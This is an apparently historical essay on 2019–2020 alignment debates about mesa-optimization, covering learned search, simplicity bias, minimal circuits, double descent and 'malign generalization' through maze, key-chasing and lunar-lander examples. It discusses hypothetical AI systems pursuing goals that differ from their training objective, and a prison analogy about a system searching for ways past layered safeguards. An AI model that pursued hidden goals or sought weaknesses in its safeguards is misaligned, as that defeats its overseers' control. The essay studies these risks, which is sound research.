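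Neither of them worked out how to force the division, but *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* describes one possible design, in which programmers write the search and the trained network supplies only the objective. One commenter on the paper thought the advantage was that programmers could train the learned objective directly towards a goal they wanted, or require it to take a certain form. The commenter assumed that the network would do no further optimizing. For the division to work, the network must also not influence the rest of the search. AlphaZero's network, for example, scores positions but also guides which moves the search examines.

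Developers compete, so it matters how much capability a system loses when its goal is kept separate from its abilities. If the loss is small, a developer who wants a readable objective can insist on one. If mixed systems are much more capable for the same money, developers who insist on a clean division will fall behind. Dai noted that avoiding mixed systems might then take global coordination. Shah's evidence that mixed systems are more efficient was weak. Evolution did not produce a clean division, but that may only be because it had no easy way to reach one.

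A commenter on the AI Impacts conversation gave a commercial reason to expect something closer to a division between a system's goal and its abilities. Customers want a general system to do whatever they ask, so developers would design it to take new objectives on request. The commenter seems right about what customers want, but a system can accept many requests without having a separable goal. Habits from training might influence how it carries out every request, much as the fourth maze program goes for green things even though its scoring part rewards only the exit.

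Shah's hope that AI systems would become easier to understand doesn't settle the question either. He expected stronger systems to use concepts that people use, and imagined researchers finding a neuron that detects when one person in a dialogue is trying to deceive another. Finding it would help an inspector a good deal, but a network could use the same concept to recognize deception or to deceive, so the discovery would not reveal what the network would do.

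Dai was more worried than Shah about a system that revises its goals. He thought this dangerous unless there was some reason to expect the system to arrive at the right values, such as that it imitated humans. It might also be acceptable if the system optimized only mildly or followed norms, so that a wrong objective would do little damage before people shut it down. But Dai asked how anyone would know that a system as messy as a human would keep optimizing mildly or following norms. A person who has never been very strategic can have an insight, or read something on the internet, and decide to become strategic.

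He asked whether Shah wanted to make use of such systems or avoid them. Shah replied that he was proposing neither, and was trying to predict what mesa-optimizers would look like if AI development followed its default path, because understanding a problem accurately tends to help solve it. He thought mixed systems might be more dangerous than the ones in the paper because they could change their objectives, but that they might instead be safer because people might convince them to adopt goals similar to human ones.

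Both follow from the same property. If argument can change what a system pursues, bad arguments and chance events can too. A fixed objective is harder to correct, but anyone who understands it correctly knows what to expect from the system. Whether a changeable or a fixed objective is better depends on who influences the system and whether they can tell when its goals have changed, and neither Dai nor Shah had evidence on that.

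### How much humans can show

Shah's best evidence was humans. They are broadly capable, yet nobody has found a part of the brain that holds their goals and could be replaced while leaving their abilities intact. Hubinger and colleagues refer to "the objective function stored in the human brain" as if there were one, though they meant the comparison with evolution only loosely. A separate dispute that winter was over whether humans meet their definition of an optimizer.

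Shah's example of the career change is weaker than it looks. The person chooses public service because it is more fulfilling, so they may have wanted fulfilment all along and changed only their plan for getting it, just as a chess program can switch from attack to defence without changing its goal. People's uncertainty about their goals is also weak evidence, since a brain could contain an objective that its owner can't find by introspection. But if "fulfilment" just means whatever a person ends up choosing, then saying that people maximize it explains nothing, since even a brick could be said to maximize behaving like a brick. Behaviour alone therefore can't show whether a brain stores an objective.

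Shah's point is also easy to confuse with the more familiar one that human goals differ from what evolution selected for. A later essay, *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, starts from the observation that people regularly trade other values off against genetic fitness, which shows this difference. But the difference doesn't show that human goals are mixed up with human abilities, because a person who cared only about comfort would also fail to maximize fitness, even if that goal were fully separate from their abilities.

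Even if human minds mix goals with abilities, trained networks might not. Humans and other animals share ancestors and are built in the same way, so they are far from independent evidence about what every optimization process produces. Developers can also choose a network's architecture and training to make it more readable, as Shah acknowledged, while brains faced no selection pressure to be readable.

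Another difference may point the other way. Evolution selects DNA, which shapes the brain only indirectly, while gradient descent sets each parameter of a network directly. In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, Hubinger and colleagues call the indirect route an "information funnel" and argue that it pushes evolution towards compact designs for brains. They thought this might favour mesa-optimizers, since a search program can be short. A compact design might also store a goal once instead of repeating parts of it in many heuristics, although they do not claim this. If so, a network's goal could be harder to separate from its abilities than a brain's, because networks lack the funnel.

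The comparison also depends on when humans acquire their goals. Shah doubted that babies are born with much built-in knowledge and thought they learn most things from experience. If a person's mixture of goals also comes largely from a lifetime of learning, the closest counterpart in AI is a system that keeps learning after its initial training. Most networks in use in 2019 had fixed parameters after training, so anything like a change of career would have had to happen in their temporary activations while they ran. Goal revision in humans is therefore better evidence about the future AGI that Shah described to AI Impacts than about the networks researchers could examine at the time.

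## 2019 to 2020: whether a preference for simple solutions favours search

Hubinger and colleagues had another reason to expect search, which doesn't depend on how varied the tasks are. Training tends to settle on simple solutions, and a search program can be a very short description of complicated behaviour. If that is right, even a network that only sees one maze might learn to search. The argument also counts against Shah's bundles of heuristics, because a bundle large enough to play good chess may take far more information to describe than a program that looks ahead.

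### Search as compression

Hubinger and colleagues reason in three steps.

1. Some tasks require a complicated policy, one that calls for different actions in a great many situations.
2. Training generally favours networks of lower complexity, so if several networks perform equally well, it tends towards one with a compressed policy.
3. A searcher is a highly compressed policy. It needs only a method for finding the right action, not a record of the right action for each situation. It can also work out which features of its surroundings matter while it runs, so training doesn't have to build in as much knowledge.

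Compression here means reducing *description length*, the number of bits it takes to write a program down. The saving could be very large in chess, where nobody could list all the positions, but a single strategy, tree search guided by heuristics, plays well in all of them. Compression needs some regularity, so a network trained on randomly labelled pictures can't do much better than memorize the labels.

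The second step assumes that training prefers simplicity, and *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* gives three sources of this preference. Designers add one deliberately when they penalize large parameters, make parts of a network share parameters, or leave out many of the connections. The architecture is another source, since neural networks tend to fit a simple function to their training data even without a penalty. The third is limited size, because a small network can represent only so much, and training has to fit more into the same space to keep improving performance.

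Hubinger and colleagues considered a hypothetical training process that looks for the program with the shortest source code that solves a task. They thought it fairly plausible that this program would be an optimizer, but were less sure how far realistic training would select for optimizers.

### A maze with a thousand turns

A single long maze illustrates the argument. A list of every turn in the maze is long, while a general program for finding a path through any maze is fairly short. So a training process that prefers short programs might produce a program that solves all mazes, even though it was trained on only one.

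They give no figures, but suppose the way out passes 1,000 junctions, with a choice of left or right at each. There are 2^1,000 possible sequences of turns, so storing one takes 1,000 bits, unless the turns follow a pattern. Suppose a route-finder takes 2,000 bits, or 250 characters of code. It receives the map as input and contains nothing about this maze, so its length stays the same however long the maze is.

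The junction rule from the earlier maze example, which takes the rightmost open passage and turns round at dead ends, is a third candidate. It is also general, but it never compares plans. It needs no map, list of routes or scores, so 300 bits seems a reasonable guess.

| Junctions on the way out | Stored list (bits) | Route search (bits) | Junction rule (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 2,000 | 300 |
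| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 300 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 300 |

The list is shorter than the route search in mazes with fewer than 2,000 junctions. Beyond that the search is shorter, and at a million junctions it is 1/500 the length of the list. Hubinger and colleagues describe this effect. But the junction rule is shorter than the search in a maze of any length, and shorter than the list in any maze with more than 300 junctions.

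A standard formalization of a preference for short programs gives each program a weight of 2^−L, where L is its length in bits. The junction rule then outweighs the route search by a factor of 2^1,700, so a training process that strictly followed this weighting would almost never produce the search. The compression argument therefore shows that general methods beat memorization once a task is large enough, but not that search beats other general methods.

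Search does better where no short rule works. In a maze with free-standing blocks, where the junction rule can fail, the 2,000-bit search might be the shortest program that gets out. Chess seems to be such a case. Nobody knows a short set of rules for choosing good moves without looking ahead, but a fairly short program can contain the rules of the game, a value for each piece and a procedure for looking a few moves ahead.

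Many other tasks may have no short solution. A program that drives a car has to contain a lot of knowledge about roads, whether or not it searches. An efficient searcher must encode knowledge of its domain, as Shah pointed out, and that knowledge adds to its description length.

### Speed, reachability and the genome

Short programs can be very slow. The simplest route search would try every sequence of turns, and 1,000 two-way junctions allow about 10^301 sequences. A faster search records the places it has reached so that it doesn't explore them twice, but this takes extra code. The junction rule and the stored list need almost no computation at each step.

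Hubinger and colleagues accept that penalizing running time during training works against search, because it favours working out useful heuristics in advance over leaving the network to optimize as it runs. They hypothesize that a penalty on description length favours mesa-optimizers and a penalty on running time disfavours them.

Most networks have a time limit even if nobody adds a time penalty, because they must finish computing before they give an output. Hubinger and colleagues therefore thought that networks with memory would be more likely to search. A recurrent network, for example, can store intermediate results and continue working on them at the next time step.

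Gradient descent also has to find a program that searches. Hubinger and colleagues call a program *reachable* if training can get to it by a path along which performance improves fairly steadily. A stored list of turns is easy to reach if the reward increases with each junction passed, because every correct turn helps, whereas a partly built route search may not help at all. How much this matters depends on how well training can escape local optima.

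"Risks from Learned Optimization" suggested that training would find search more easily in larger and more flexible networks, since they can represent more algorithms. But enlarging a network also weakens one source of simplicity bias, because a larger network has less need to compress what it learns.

Lastly, they concede that ordinary training lacks evolution's information bottleneck, although something similar might appear where developers train one system to design others. The human genome holds about six billion bits, far too few to specify each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections separately. So humans, the best-known case of one optimizer producing another, evolved under a pressure towards compact designs that most networks don't face.

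### Whether the smallest circuit can search

Hubinger and colleagues also conjectured that neither the smallest nor the shallowest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer, though they called this speculative. A Boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of gates without loops, in which each gate combines one or two bits into one. Its size is the number of gates. Its depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output, which determines how fast the circuit runs if its gates can work in parallel.

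The idea came from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI. *Open question* (Christiano, 2018) considers a circuit that predicts well only because it has worked out that doing so serves some aim of its own. A smaller circuit could predict well without that reasoning. Christiano therefore suspected that the fastest way to solve a problem never involves such a system.

This intuition supports a weaker claim than the later conjecture, because a circuit could drop the reasoning about whether to predict well and still need to search for a good prediction. Christiano also doubted that the question mattered much in itself, because almost all realistic learning methods strongly prefer simplicity anyway, but he thought that work on it might produce useful concepts for more important problems.

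In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (September 2019), Hubinger argued that selecting for speed would not reliably prevent learned search. His main worry was that the search might find a harmful model, which could happen only if a fast circuit searched at all. He considered tasks such as classifying an image according to a set of labelled examples. The examples differ from task to task, so no single fixed classifier is right for all of them. Hubinger thought the fastest solution might be to train a classifier for each task, as people do, which would mean searching through possible classifiers.

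He expected a lookup table to be smaller than the learning procedure when there are only a few such problems. But each additional problem makes the table larger, while the learning procedure stays the same size. If the learning procedure takes a million gates and each stored solution takes 1,000, the table is smaller only when there are fewer than 1,000 problems.

The post also contains a formal proof, which combines a set of tasks into one environment that begins by drawing a task at random. If the smallest circuit for the set behaves badly on one of the tasks, so does the smallest circuit for the combined environment. A commenter noticed that the proof never uses the assumption that the circuit searches, and would also work for many other properties. Hubinger agreed that the result could be more general, and explained that the discussion of search made the proof's assumptions plausible.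 The claim that the fastest solution to some tasks involves search is therefore a premise of the argument, and the proof does not support it.

Shah questioned this premise in October 2019, in issue 71 of the Alignment Newsletter and in a comment on the post. He called the hypothesis intriguing, but he didn't see why the fastest program would have to learn a policy when it could already contain the best one. A program that faces several possible tasks could identify the task with a series of "if" conditions and then carry out the right policy. People use machine learning to recognize images because they don't know how to write such a program, but it would be faster if they could find one. The pressure that removes other unnecessary computation should also replace a search with its result.

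Hubinger replied that a table would lose under his measure, because the measure counts width as well as depth. He also doubted that tables would always be best even if only speed counted. His example was finding the minimum of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function. He would be surprised if anything were faster than a method like gradient descent over the infinite set of such functions, and he thought the same would probably hold for a large finite set.

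Shah accepted that a table can't cover infinitely many inputs, although he noted that real systems face only finitely many. He still thought the fastest solution would be a combination of very good heuristics that solve the problem directly. In his view, a system learns because it doesn't know enough about a problem to start with good heuristics, not because learning is fast.

Much of this disagreement depends on what "fast" means. A table with an entry for every possible 100-bit input would have 2^100 entries, or about 10^30, which is too many to build. But it would be shallow, because it could find the right entry in 100 stages, each using one bit of the input to discard half of the remaining entries. A search that takes 10,000 steps in sequence may need far fewer gates but is much deeper. Shah's argument is therefore stronger if speed means depth, and Hubinger's is stronger if it means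 the total number of gates. Even a shallow circuit could search to some extent, by scoring many candidates in parallel.

Real training doesn't select for either kind of minimal circuit. Developers usually fix a network's size and depth before they train it, so training doesn't directly favour a program that uses less of the network. A separate argument against learned search in 2022 started from this fact.

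### Simplicity in very large networks

In December 2019, Hubinger argued in two posts that simplicity would continue to matter as developers built larger networks. One might have expected the preference for simplicity to fade, because size limits force less compression in larger networks and because, in Bayesian statistics, enough data outweighs whatever preferences one started with. Hubinger based his argument on a phenomenon called *double descent*.

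Double descent is a pattern in a model's test error, which is its error on data it did not train on. Classical statistics predicts that as a model grows, this error first falls and then rises, because a large model starts to fit chance patterns in its training data. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues found that the error can fall again once the model grows past the *interpolation threshold*, where it is just large enough to fit its training data perfectly.

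In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) used gradient descent to fit a polynomial of degree 1,000 to a set of points. The polynomial had far more coefficients than it needed, but the curve still stayed close to the true function while passing through all the points.

Hubinger's *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"* (2019) described the main experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues, who found double descent in several kinds of network that classify images or translate text. It appeared when they made the networks larger and when they trained a network of fixed size for longer. In one case, four and a half times as much training data increased the test error, because the network could then only just fit it all. Incorrect labels in the training data made the peak in the test error considerably higher.

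OpenAI's *Deep double descent* suggests an explanation. At the threshold, effectively only one model fits the training data, and having to fit every error in the data ruins it. Beyond the threshold, many models fit, and gradient descent tends to find a good one, though OpenAI said researchers did not yet know why.

Hubinger took this to mean that inductive biases matter a great deal in large networks. Training performance can't distinguish between models that all fit the data perfectly, so the biases determine which one training produces, and this selection improves the results. He thought this was strong evidence that implicit preferences for simplicity and speed are critical to modern machine learning. He added that such preferences also strongly favour mesa-optimizers, since optimizers are simple, compressed policies.

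Only half of this fits what he and his colleagues had written in June, when they hypothesized that a preference for speed works against mesa-optimizers. If large networks do well because training prefers both simple and fast solutions, the effect on search depends on which preference is stronger, and double descent does not show which one is.

Shah asked Hubinger at a conference why he thought double descent was so important. Hubinger answered in *Inductive biases stick around* (2019), which makes the stronger claim that larger models can be simpler than smaller ones. He argued that among models that fit the training data perfectly, the larger ones do better on test data because they match the biases of gradient descent more closely. If those biases are roughly a preference for simplicity, the larger models must be simpler.

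Larger networks have more parameters, but Hubinger suggested that they might have less "essential complexity" if one could ignore the random noise in those parameters. He limited the claim to models with no training error, and accepted that before this point a larger model may well be more complex.

Matthew Barnett found the claim implausible and asked whether a person's mental model of a dog should then be simpler than the one in an image classifier. Hubinger replied that the comparison applies only when both have learned from the same amount of data. A brain has presumably learned about dogs from far more data than any classifier, so its model is probably more complicated.

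Nobody had measured how simple these networks were, which weakens the argument. Hubinger inferred their simplicity from their better performance on new data, citing Occam's razor to argue that if two models fit the data equally well, the one that generalizes better must be simpler. By this rule, any improvement in test error would count as evidence of simplicity, even one that had nothing to do with short programs.

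Shah drew the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. He believed that larger models are more complex, and he was more confident of this than of double descent being a general effect, so he suspected that something strange was going on with double descent. He accepted that it occurs in some situations but doubted that it occurs in most realistic ones. Another commenter pointed out that it disappears when developers stop training as soon as the error on held-out data stops improving, and said that developers do this in all realistic settings.

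Shah also expected powerful AI systems to have too few parameters to fit all their data, because there is so much of it. Even the largest version of GPT-2 had not fully fitted its training text. If he was right, these systems would never reach the region that Hubinger's claim was about. Simplicity might still matter for such systems, since *You Are What You Eat* (2025) describes a theory in which Bayesian learning sometimes prefers a simpler, less accurate model to an accurate but more complex one. Shah didn't think the case for mesa-optimization should depend on double descent. Humans also have too few parameters for their data in this sense, and he thought they should still count as mesa-optimizers.

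### Simple by which measure

John Maxwell, another commenter on *Inductive biases stick around*, thought the discussion mixed up two meanings of "simple". A function can be simple because it has a short description, or because it is smooth, meaning that a small change in the input produces only a small change in the output. A square wave, which jumps between two values at regular intervals, has a short description but is not smooth, while a curve that wanders gently at random is smooth but takes many bits to describe.

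Common training techniques can affect a network's smoothness without affecting the length of its description, or the other way round. Penalizing large parameters makes a network smoother, for example, while rounding them off shortens its description. The case for expecting mesa-optimizers depends on a bias towards short descriptions. If gradient descent is instead biased towards smooth functions, Maxwell saw no clear reason to expect it to find mesa-optimizers.

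He added that even if smooth functions are also compressible, this wouldn't show that gradient descent is likely to find optimizers. The functions it finds and optimizers might both have short descriptions without overlapping, just as cats and dogs are both mammals but no cat is a dog. The junction rule, for example, is a short program that isn't an optimizer. Maxwell did expect short descriptions to matter in the long run, because an AGI would have to remove redundancy from its thinking to stay competitive.

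Filan put the same problem to Hubinger on AXRP in February 2021, asking in which "languages" optimizers are simple. He mentioned the size of a network's parameters and the number of its layers. Hubinger said he didn't know, but guessed that writing a basic search into an ordinary network's parameters would not be very hard, and that it would be easier with many layers or a recurrent network. He agreed with Filan that selecting for few layers would work against search, because a searcher needs time to generate options and refine them.

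Hubinger suggested Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result, as a general measure of simplicity. Search seems to have a low Kolmogorov complexity, and he cited work by Joar Skalse and others that relates this measure to the functions networks are likely to compute before training. But no procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, and Hubinger said that the biases of gradient descent are more complicated. He admitted that he had no strong results showing that networks would easily learn to search.

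Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the programming language, although changing the language alters it by no more than a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two. If the translator is 10,000 bits long, changing the language hardly matters when comparing a search with a list of a million turns, but it could easily reverse the order of a 2,000-bit search and a 300-bit rule. So even if networks do prefer low Kolmogorov complexity, that preference is little help in predicting which of several short methods they will learn.

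One feature of how networks encode programs counts against search. A later comment on *Inductive biases stick around* points out that search programs are short mainly because they repeat the same few instructions many times. A basic network uses each parameter only once per run, so every repetition needs its own copy of the parameters, and gradient descent would have to learn each copy separately. Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, apply the same parameters to every piece of a text, but in parallel, so one application can't build on the result of another. Recurrent networks can reuse their parameters in sequence.

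This could greatly change the maze figures. If 1,500 of the route search's 2,000 bits describe a single round of searching, and finding the exit takes 1,000 rounds, a network that can't loop has to store the round 1,000 times. That takes 1.5 million bits, compared with 1,000 bits for the list of turns. The junction rule doesn't have this problem because it makes one decision at each junction, and the network runs again at the next one with the same parameters.

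On AXRP, Hubinger gave a broader defence, arguing that machine learning works because it finds simple functions. The world has fairly simple laws, so simple functions tend to stay correct in new situations. A lookup table that did everything a good optimizer does would be enormous, and nobody could collect enough data to train it. He therefore expected developers to keep using methods that select for short descriptions more than for speed, and he thought this would favour search even in language models. Such a model might generate several possible continuations and choose among them, as people often do when looking for the right word.

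This is a convincing argument against lookup tables, but Shah expected training to produce heuristics that generalize, and these can also have short descriptions. Hubinger himself guessed that OpenAI Five consisted mostly of heuristics, with little search and no very coherent objective, and that most systems of the time were similar. He expected this to change as developers used more computation to train and run networks.

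## December 2019 to January 2020: harmful generalization without an explicit search

Matthew Barnett argued in two posts, *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (December 2019) and *Malign generalization without internal search* (12 January 2020), that learned search isn't the only danger. In his view, a network made entirely of heuristics could stay skilful in a new situation and use its skill for the wrong purpose. Most networks of the time probably consisted of heuristics, but if he was right, that alone didn't make them safe.

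### A network that chases keys

Barnett objected that Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer excluded humans, who were supposed to be the standard example of a mesa-optimizer. He thought it also excluded some clear failures of inner alignment.

His example of such a failure uses Chests and Keys, a game he had designed. A player moves through a maze and earns rewards by opening chests with keys. Suppose the training mazes contain many chests and few keys. Almost every key then leads to a reward, so "go to the nearest key" works nearly as well as trying to open chests. In a new maze with fifty keys and two chests, a player that follows this rule will spend most of its time collecting keys it can't use.

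Barnett imagined using reinforcement learning to train a small feedforward network on this game. Such a network passes each input through its layers once and has no memory. It might learn to move towards a key when it sees one and along the wall when it doesn't, which requires no map or comparison of routes. Someone watching might think the network was planning how to get as many keys as possible, which would predict its moves well but be wrong about how it chooses them.

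Barnett acknowledged that the network does select in one place: its last step, which picks the move with the highest score. One could argue that this counts as a search, since the 2019 definition sets no minimum number of candidates. But a route-searching program scores a move by working out where it leads and checking the result against a goal, whereas this network's score for "left" comes directly from its rule. If picking the highest score were enough, an image classifier that picks the highest-scoring label would also be an optimizer, and Hubinger and colleagues say that it generally isn't.

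Neither post reports a training run, so Barnett was assuming that the network would learn this rule. His objection to the definition requires only that some network could learn it, which seems safe to assume.

### Malign generalization

Barnett suggested that researchers describe the problem as *malign generalization*, a term he credited to Hjalmar Wijk. Malign generalization occurs when a system trained on one objective does something so bad once in use that its designers would rather it had failed completely. Hubinger commented that Wijk had taken the term from a post by Paul Christiano and used it slightly differently.

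Incompetence limits the harm that most faulty systems can do. A delivery robot that drives skilfully to the wrong place, for example, may do more damage than one that stops in an unfamiliar street. Barnett thought the term kept the useful part of the 2019 account without assuming anything about search. That part was the concern that a system's abilities might carry over to new situations when its alignment does not.

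The key-chasing network is a better example of the mechanism than of the harm. Collecting useless keys is hardly worse than standing still, so the network's generalization is wrong but not malign by Barnett's definition.

### Whether humans meet the definition

Barnett argued that most of the optimization people do is implicit. He thought the brain usually considers at most three or four alternatives before an action, so most of the optimization goes into producing those few candidates. If there are 1,024 possible actions, narrowing them to four takes eight bits of selection, and choosing one of the four takes only two more. He also saw little reason to believe that the brain makes this last choice by comparing the candidates against an explicit objective. He cited no neuroscience for either claim about the brain.

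Wei Dai was unconvinced. He thought the attackers of 11 September 2001 must have searched through possible plans for ones that scored well on an objective, and he asked Barnett for examples of humans who had been highly dangerous without doing this. Barnett agreed that someone who lists possible actions in a spreadsheet, writes down their costs and picks the cheapest meets the definition, and that terrorist organizations may deliberate this way a lot. But he was thinking of more typical human activity, such as walking around, looking for food, talking to people or working at a job.

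Dai also questioned the importance of the two bits. He suggested that if people's choices continually train their heuristics, the selection stage may be the most important part, even though the heuristics contribute most to each choice. He asked what Barnett meant by "explicit", since an objective could be encoded in the connections of a neural network. Barnett replied that he would call an objective explicit only if someone could easily extract it, and he predicted that extracting a coherent reward function from a human brain would be very difficult.

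Whether an objective counts as "explicit" then depends partly on the observer's tools. An objective that nobody can extract from a brain today might be easy to extract in twenty years, even if the brain hasn't changed. Barnett's prediction still matters for anyone who hopes to read out a network's objective, but it doesn't show that brains lack one.

Dai twice asked for a realistic case of malign generalization without mesa-optimization. He added that if Barnett had none and only wanted to keep the possibility open, that was worth pointing out too. Barnett admitted that he hadn't argued this part adequately and said there was about a 50 percent chance he would write a post with detailed examples. In the meantime, he argued briefly that humans are dangerous but aren't mesa-optimizers, so malign generalization doesn't require one.

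That argument works only if humans can be dangerous without planning in a way that meets the definition. Barnett had shown at most that people don't plan this way most of the time, and Dai's example suggests that they sometimes do when they are most dangerous.

### Three prisoners

Another commenter made the same point with the example of someone trying to get out of debt, who does some explicit optimization among many other things. Barnett answered that very little human behaviour is like this. He thought that treating people as maximizers of a single utility function leads to predictable errors, and that evolution would soon make those errors if it used this model to keep humans aligned with genetic fitness.

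The commenter then described an architect designing prisons for three people. Alice is obsessed with escape, and she eats, works and makes friends only as far as it helps her get out. Carol spends her days reading and socializing and has no plan to escape, though she would walk out if she came across an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day. He spends half of the remaining hour watching the guards and learning the layout, and the other half thinking hard about escape plans before he goes to sleep.

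Bob resembles Carol for 96 percent of the day, but the architect should treat him like Alice. Suppose the prison has five layers of security, each 90 percent reliable. If the layers fail independently, the chance that all five fail when Carol tries the door is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. That figure is a poor guide to Bob's chance of escaping, because he will look for a way to make all five fail at once. The commenter expected Alice to find a good plan sooner than Bob, but not vastly sooner. The commenter concluded that a system is dangerous if explicit optimization for a bad goal explains even a modest part of its behaviour.

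The comparison is a good reply to Barnett's argument about humans. It also counts against his broader claim, because the time Bob spends searching for plans makes him more dangerous than Carol. Carol, who is the closest of the three to a system of pure heuristics, does not escape from the prison.

It would hold her less reliably if there were many copies of her. Developers can run a million copies of one network, and if each had one chance in 100,000 of getting past its safeguards, about ten would get past them. The copies would also have the same faults, so one unusual situation might affect many of them at once. Systems that never plan could therefore still do serious harm, though they wouldn't look for weaknesses in the safeguards as Bob does.

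Shah thought Barnett and the commenter did not really disagree. In his version of the argument for risk, a system's abilities might generalize while its objective does not, where "objective" means whatever goal best explains the system's behaviour. A system can be risky in this way even if it doesn't always meet the 2019 definition. But Shah thought the definition affected which solutions people would try. Someone who accepted it might develop tools for finding the mesa-objective in a network's parameters and checking that it was good. Shah didn't expect such tools to work on a system like Bob.

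### Goals that differ from the training objective

Vladimir Mikulik, who had co-written *Risks from Learned Optimization*, agreed with Barnett that mesa-optimization was too specific a description of the practical worry. He said that in hindsight the paper could have taken a broader view of what causes malign generalization. But he thought it would be too limiting to talk only about malign generalization. He expected solutions to come from a definite view of how agents work, with reasons to think it applied to real systems and some structure that researchers could exploit.

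Shah replied that if "mesa-optimizer" doesn't describe humans, mesa-optimization can't be the right view, and researchers should fall back on the idea of malign generalization while they look for a better one.

Mikulik then separated two claims that the paper had combined. The first, which he called *Optimisers*, is that optimization is a good description of how agents work, and he was happy to drop it. The second, *Mesa≠Base*, is that a system's own goals generally differ from the reward used to train it, however those goals are best described. He considered this the main claim, and humans fit it even if they aren't optimizers. If a system's goals differ from the reward in any way, pursuing them competently can produce arbitrarily bad results by the standard of the reward.

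Barnett thought that even this might assume too much. He argued that when people don't understand a phenomenon, they should describe what they observe, because a wrong theory leads to wrong inferences. His example was a researcher who assumes that a network is an optimizer and uses interpretability tools to look for an objective that doesn't exist.

Mikulik agreed with the principle but applied it differently. He thought optimization was too much theory, but goals were not. He argued that any account that includes goals should be able to distinguish what a system pursues from the criterion used to select it. This seems right, but it leaves open whether a given network has goals. Someone who doubts that the key-chasing network wants keys can also doubt Mesa≠Base for that network.

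Barnett suggested redefining "mesa-optimizer" in terms of the *intentional stance*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for explaining a system's behaviour by treating it as having goals. A network that reliably went after keys would then count as a mesa-optimizer regardless of how it worked internally. Mikulik wanted a term that didn't depend on a particular view of what goals are. He pointed out that neuroscientists can study motivation in the brain and that people experience it directly, so there may be more to goals than an observer's interpretation. Hubinger later rejected the intentional stance in his AXRP interview, as part of his argument for defining optimizers by their internals.

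Shah distinguished three levels of generality in the thread. He gave no examples, but the maze programs supply two of those below.

| Level | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Most general | The network behaves very badly in a new situation, in any way | A spacecraft shuts off its engines over ground of an unfamiliar colour |
| Middle | The network behaves as if it had a goal, and the goal differs from the base objective | The network heads for keys instead of opening chests |
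| Most specific | The network contains an explicit search, an explicit world model and an explicit utility function | The route search awards points for reaching the arrow |

Shah worried about the middle level, but thought that most readers of the 2019 paper came away worried about the most specific one. He wanted researchers to test their proposals against the middle level. Ideally a proposal would work at the most general level too, but he didn't expect that and wouldn't necessarily reject one that failed there. If people worried about the wrong level, he preferred it to be the most general one, probably because a solution that works there also covers the other two.

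Mikulik basically agreed, and admitted that by "mesa-optimiser" he usually meant the middle level, although the paper's definition didn't strictly allow it.

Shah seems to have used the word in the same way. In issue 78 of the Alignment Newsletter (26 December 2019), he strongly agreed with Barnett's first post and said most powerful AI systems were very unlikely to be optimizers as the paper defined them. Yet in August he had given AI Impacts his 70 percent estimate for a mesa-optimizer, and he still counted humans as mesa-optimizers. These statements are consistent only if he sometimes used "mesa-optimizer" to mean a system that pursues goals competently, whether or not it contains an explicit search and a separate objective.

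Shah expected malign generalization to be a problem for real AI systems and hoped that researchers would not specialize in explicit search. He also disclosed that Barnett had written the post right after the two had discussed the topic, so his agreement was not independent evidence.

Hubinger called Barnett's question one of the major open questions about inner alignment. He thought, though he was uncertain, that all the models that worried him most would in a meaningful sense search internally, at least as much as humans do. If so, he thought researchers might have the advantage of being able to divide such models into parts, through either the design of the network or tools for inspecting it.

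### A lander that seeks red ground

In his second post, Barnett responds to Dai's request for examples and to Hubinger's view that the worrying models would search. He begins with a *switch-case agent*, named after the programming statement that runs different code for different cases. The agent repeatedly works out which of several states the world is in and carries out the sequence of actions assigned to that state, without ever comparing possible actions.

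Barnett applied this to the lunar lander from Gym, OpenAI's collection of environments for reinforcement learning. The player controls a spacecraft and earns a reward for setting it down on a landing pad, which is the ground between two flags. Barnett supposed that the designers also paint every pad red during training. The network could then earn just as much reward by learning to look for red ground and ignore the flags. He wrote its behaviour as three cases.

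| Position of the red ground | Left thruster | Right thruster |
|---|---|---|
| To the left | 45% | 50% |
| To the right | 50% | 45% |
| Directly below | 35% | 35% |

Now suppose that the real pad is blue and a crater to the lander's left is red.

1. The lander detects red ground to its left and runs the right thruster slightly harder, which steers it to the left.
2. It repeats this until the red ground is directly below, correcting itself if it drifts too far.
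3. It lowers both thrusters to 35 percent and descends into the crater.

The flags around the blue pad have no effect at any step. The lander steers as well in the new situation as it did in training, but it ends up in the wrong place.

Barnett called this a catastrophe but added in a note that the word might be too strong, since the lander does come down safely in the crater. For readers who wanted a worse result, he suggested a vehicle on the Moon that drives into a red crater when it should have stopped and waited for instructions. This version fits his definition of malign generalization better, because a vehicle that stopped would cause much less trouble.

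Barnett thought one could say that the lander mistakes the crater for a pad, but could equally say that it has a different goal from its designers, because it is right about where the red ground is. He concluded that if the failure isn't an error about the facts, nobody can expect the lander to correct itself as it learns more about the world. Its three cases have no way to use the information that pads lie between flags.

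A commenter extended the comparison, suggesting that if "mistaken" and "has the wrong goal" describe the lander equally well, both may be human ways of talking about a system that has neither beliefs nor goals. The commenter had no better terms to offer.

Another commenter compared the lander with ants, which may follow simple rules without any internal search. A colony can search an area effectively, but its ants sometimes walk in a circle until they die, which would be hard to predict from the rules. This is a real example of heuristics failing badly, but it differs from the lander case because the circling ants no longer do anything useful, while the lander still flies well.

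### Objectives in pieces

Hubinger accepted that simple examples like the lander were possible, but he doubted that they would scale up, because he still thought a system would need optimization to have abilities robust enough to pose a serious risk. He was "pretty uncertain about that".

Barnett had anticipated this objection. He imagined the same outer loop with a huge number of subroutines, some of which could do very complicated things, such as proving a given theorem or finding the fastest route to Paris. He saw no fundamental limit to how competent such an agent could become.

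Hubinger saw this larger agent as an optimizer with a piecewise objective that depends on a switch statement. The agent optimizes for one thing in one state of the world and for something else in another. He found this quite plausible, and it fit neatly into the 2019 framework.

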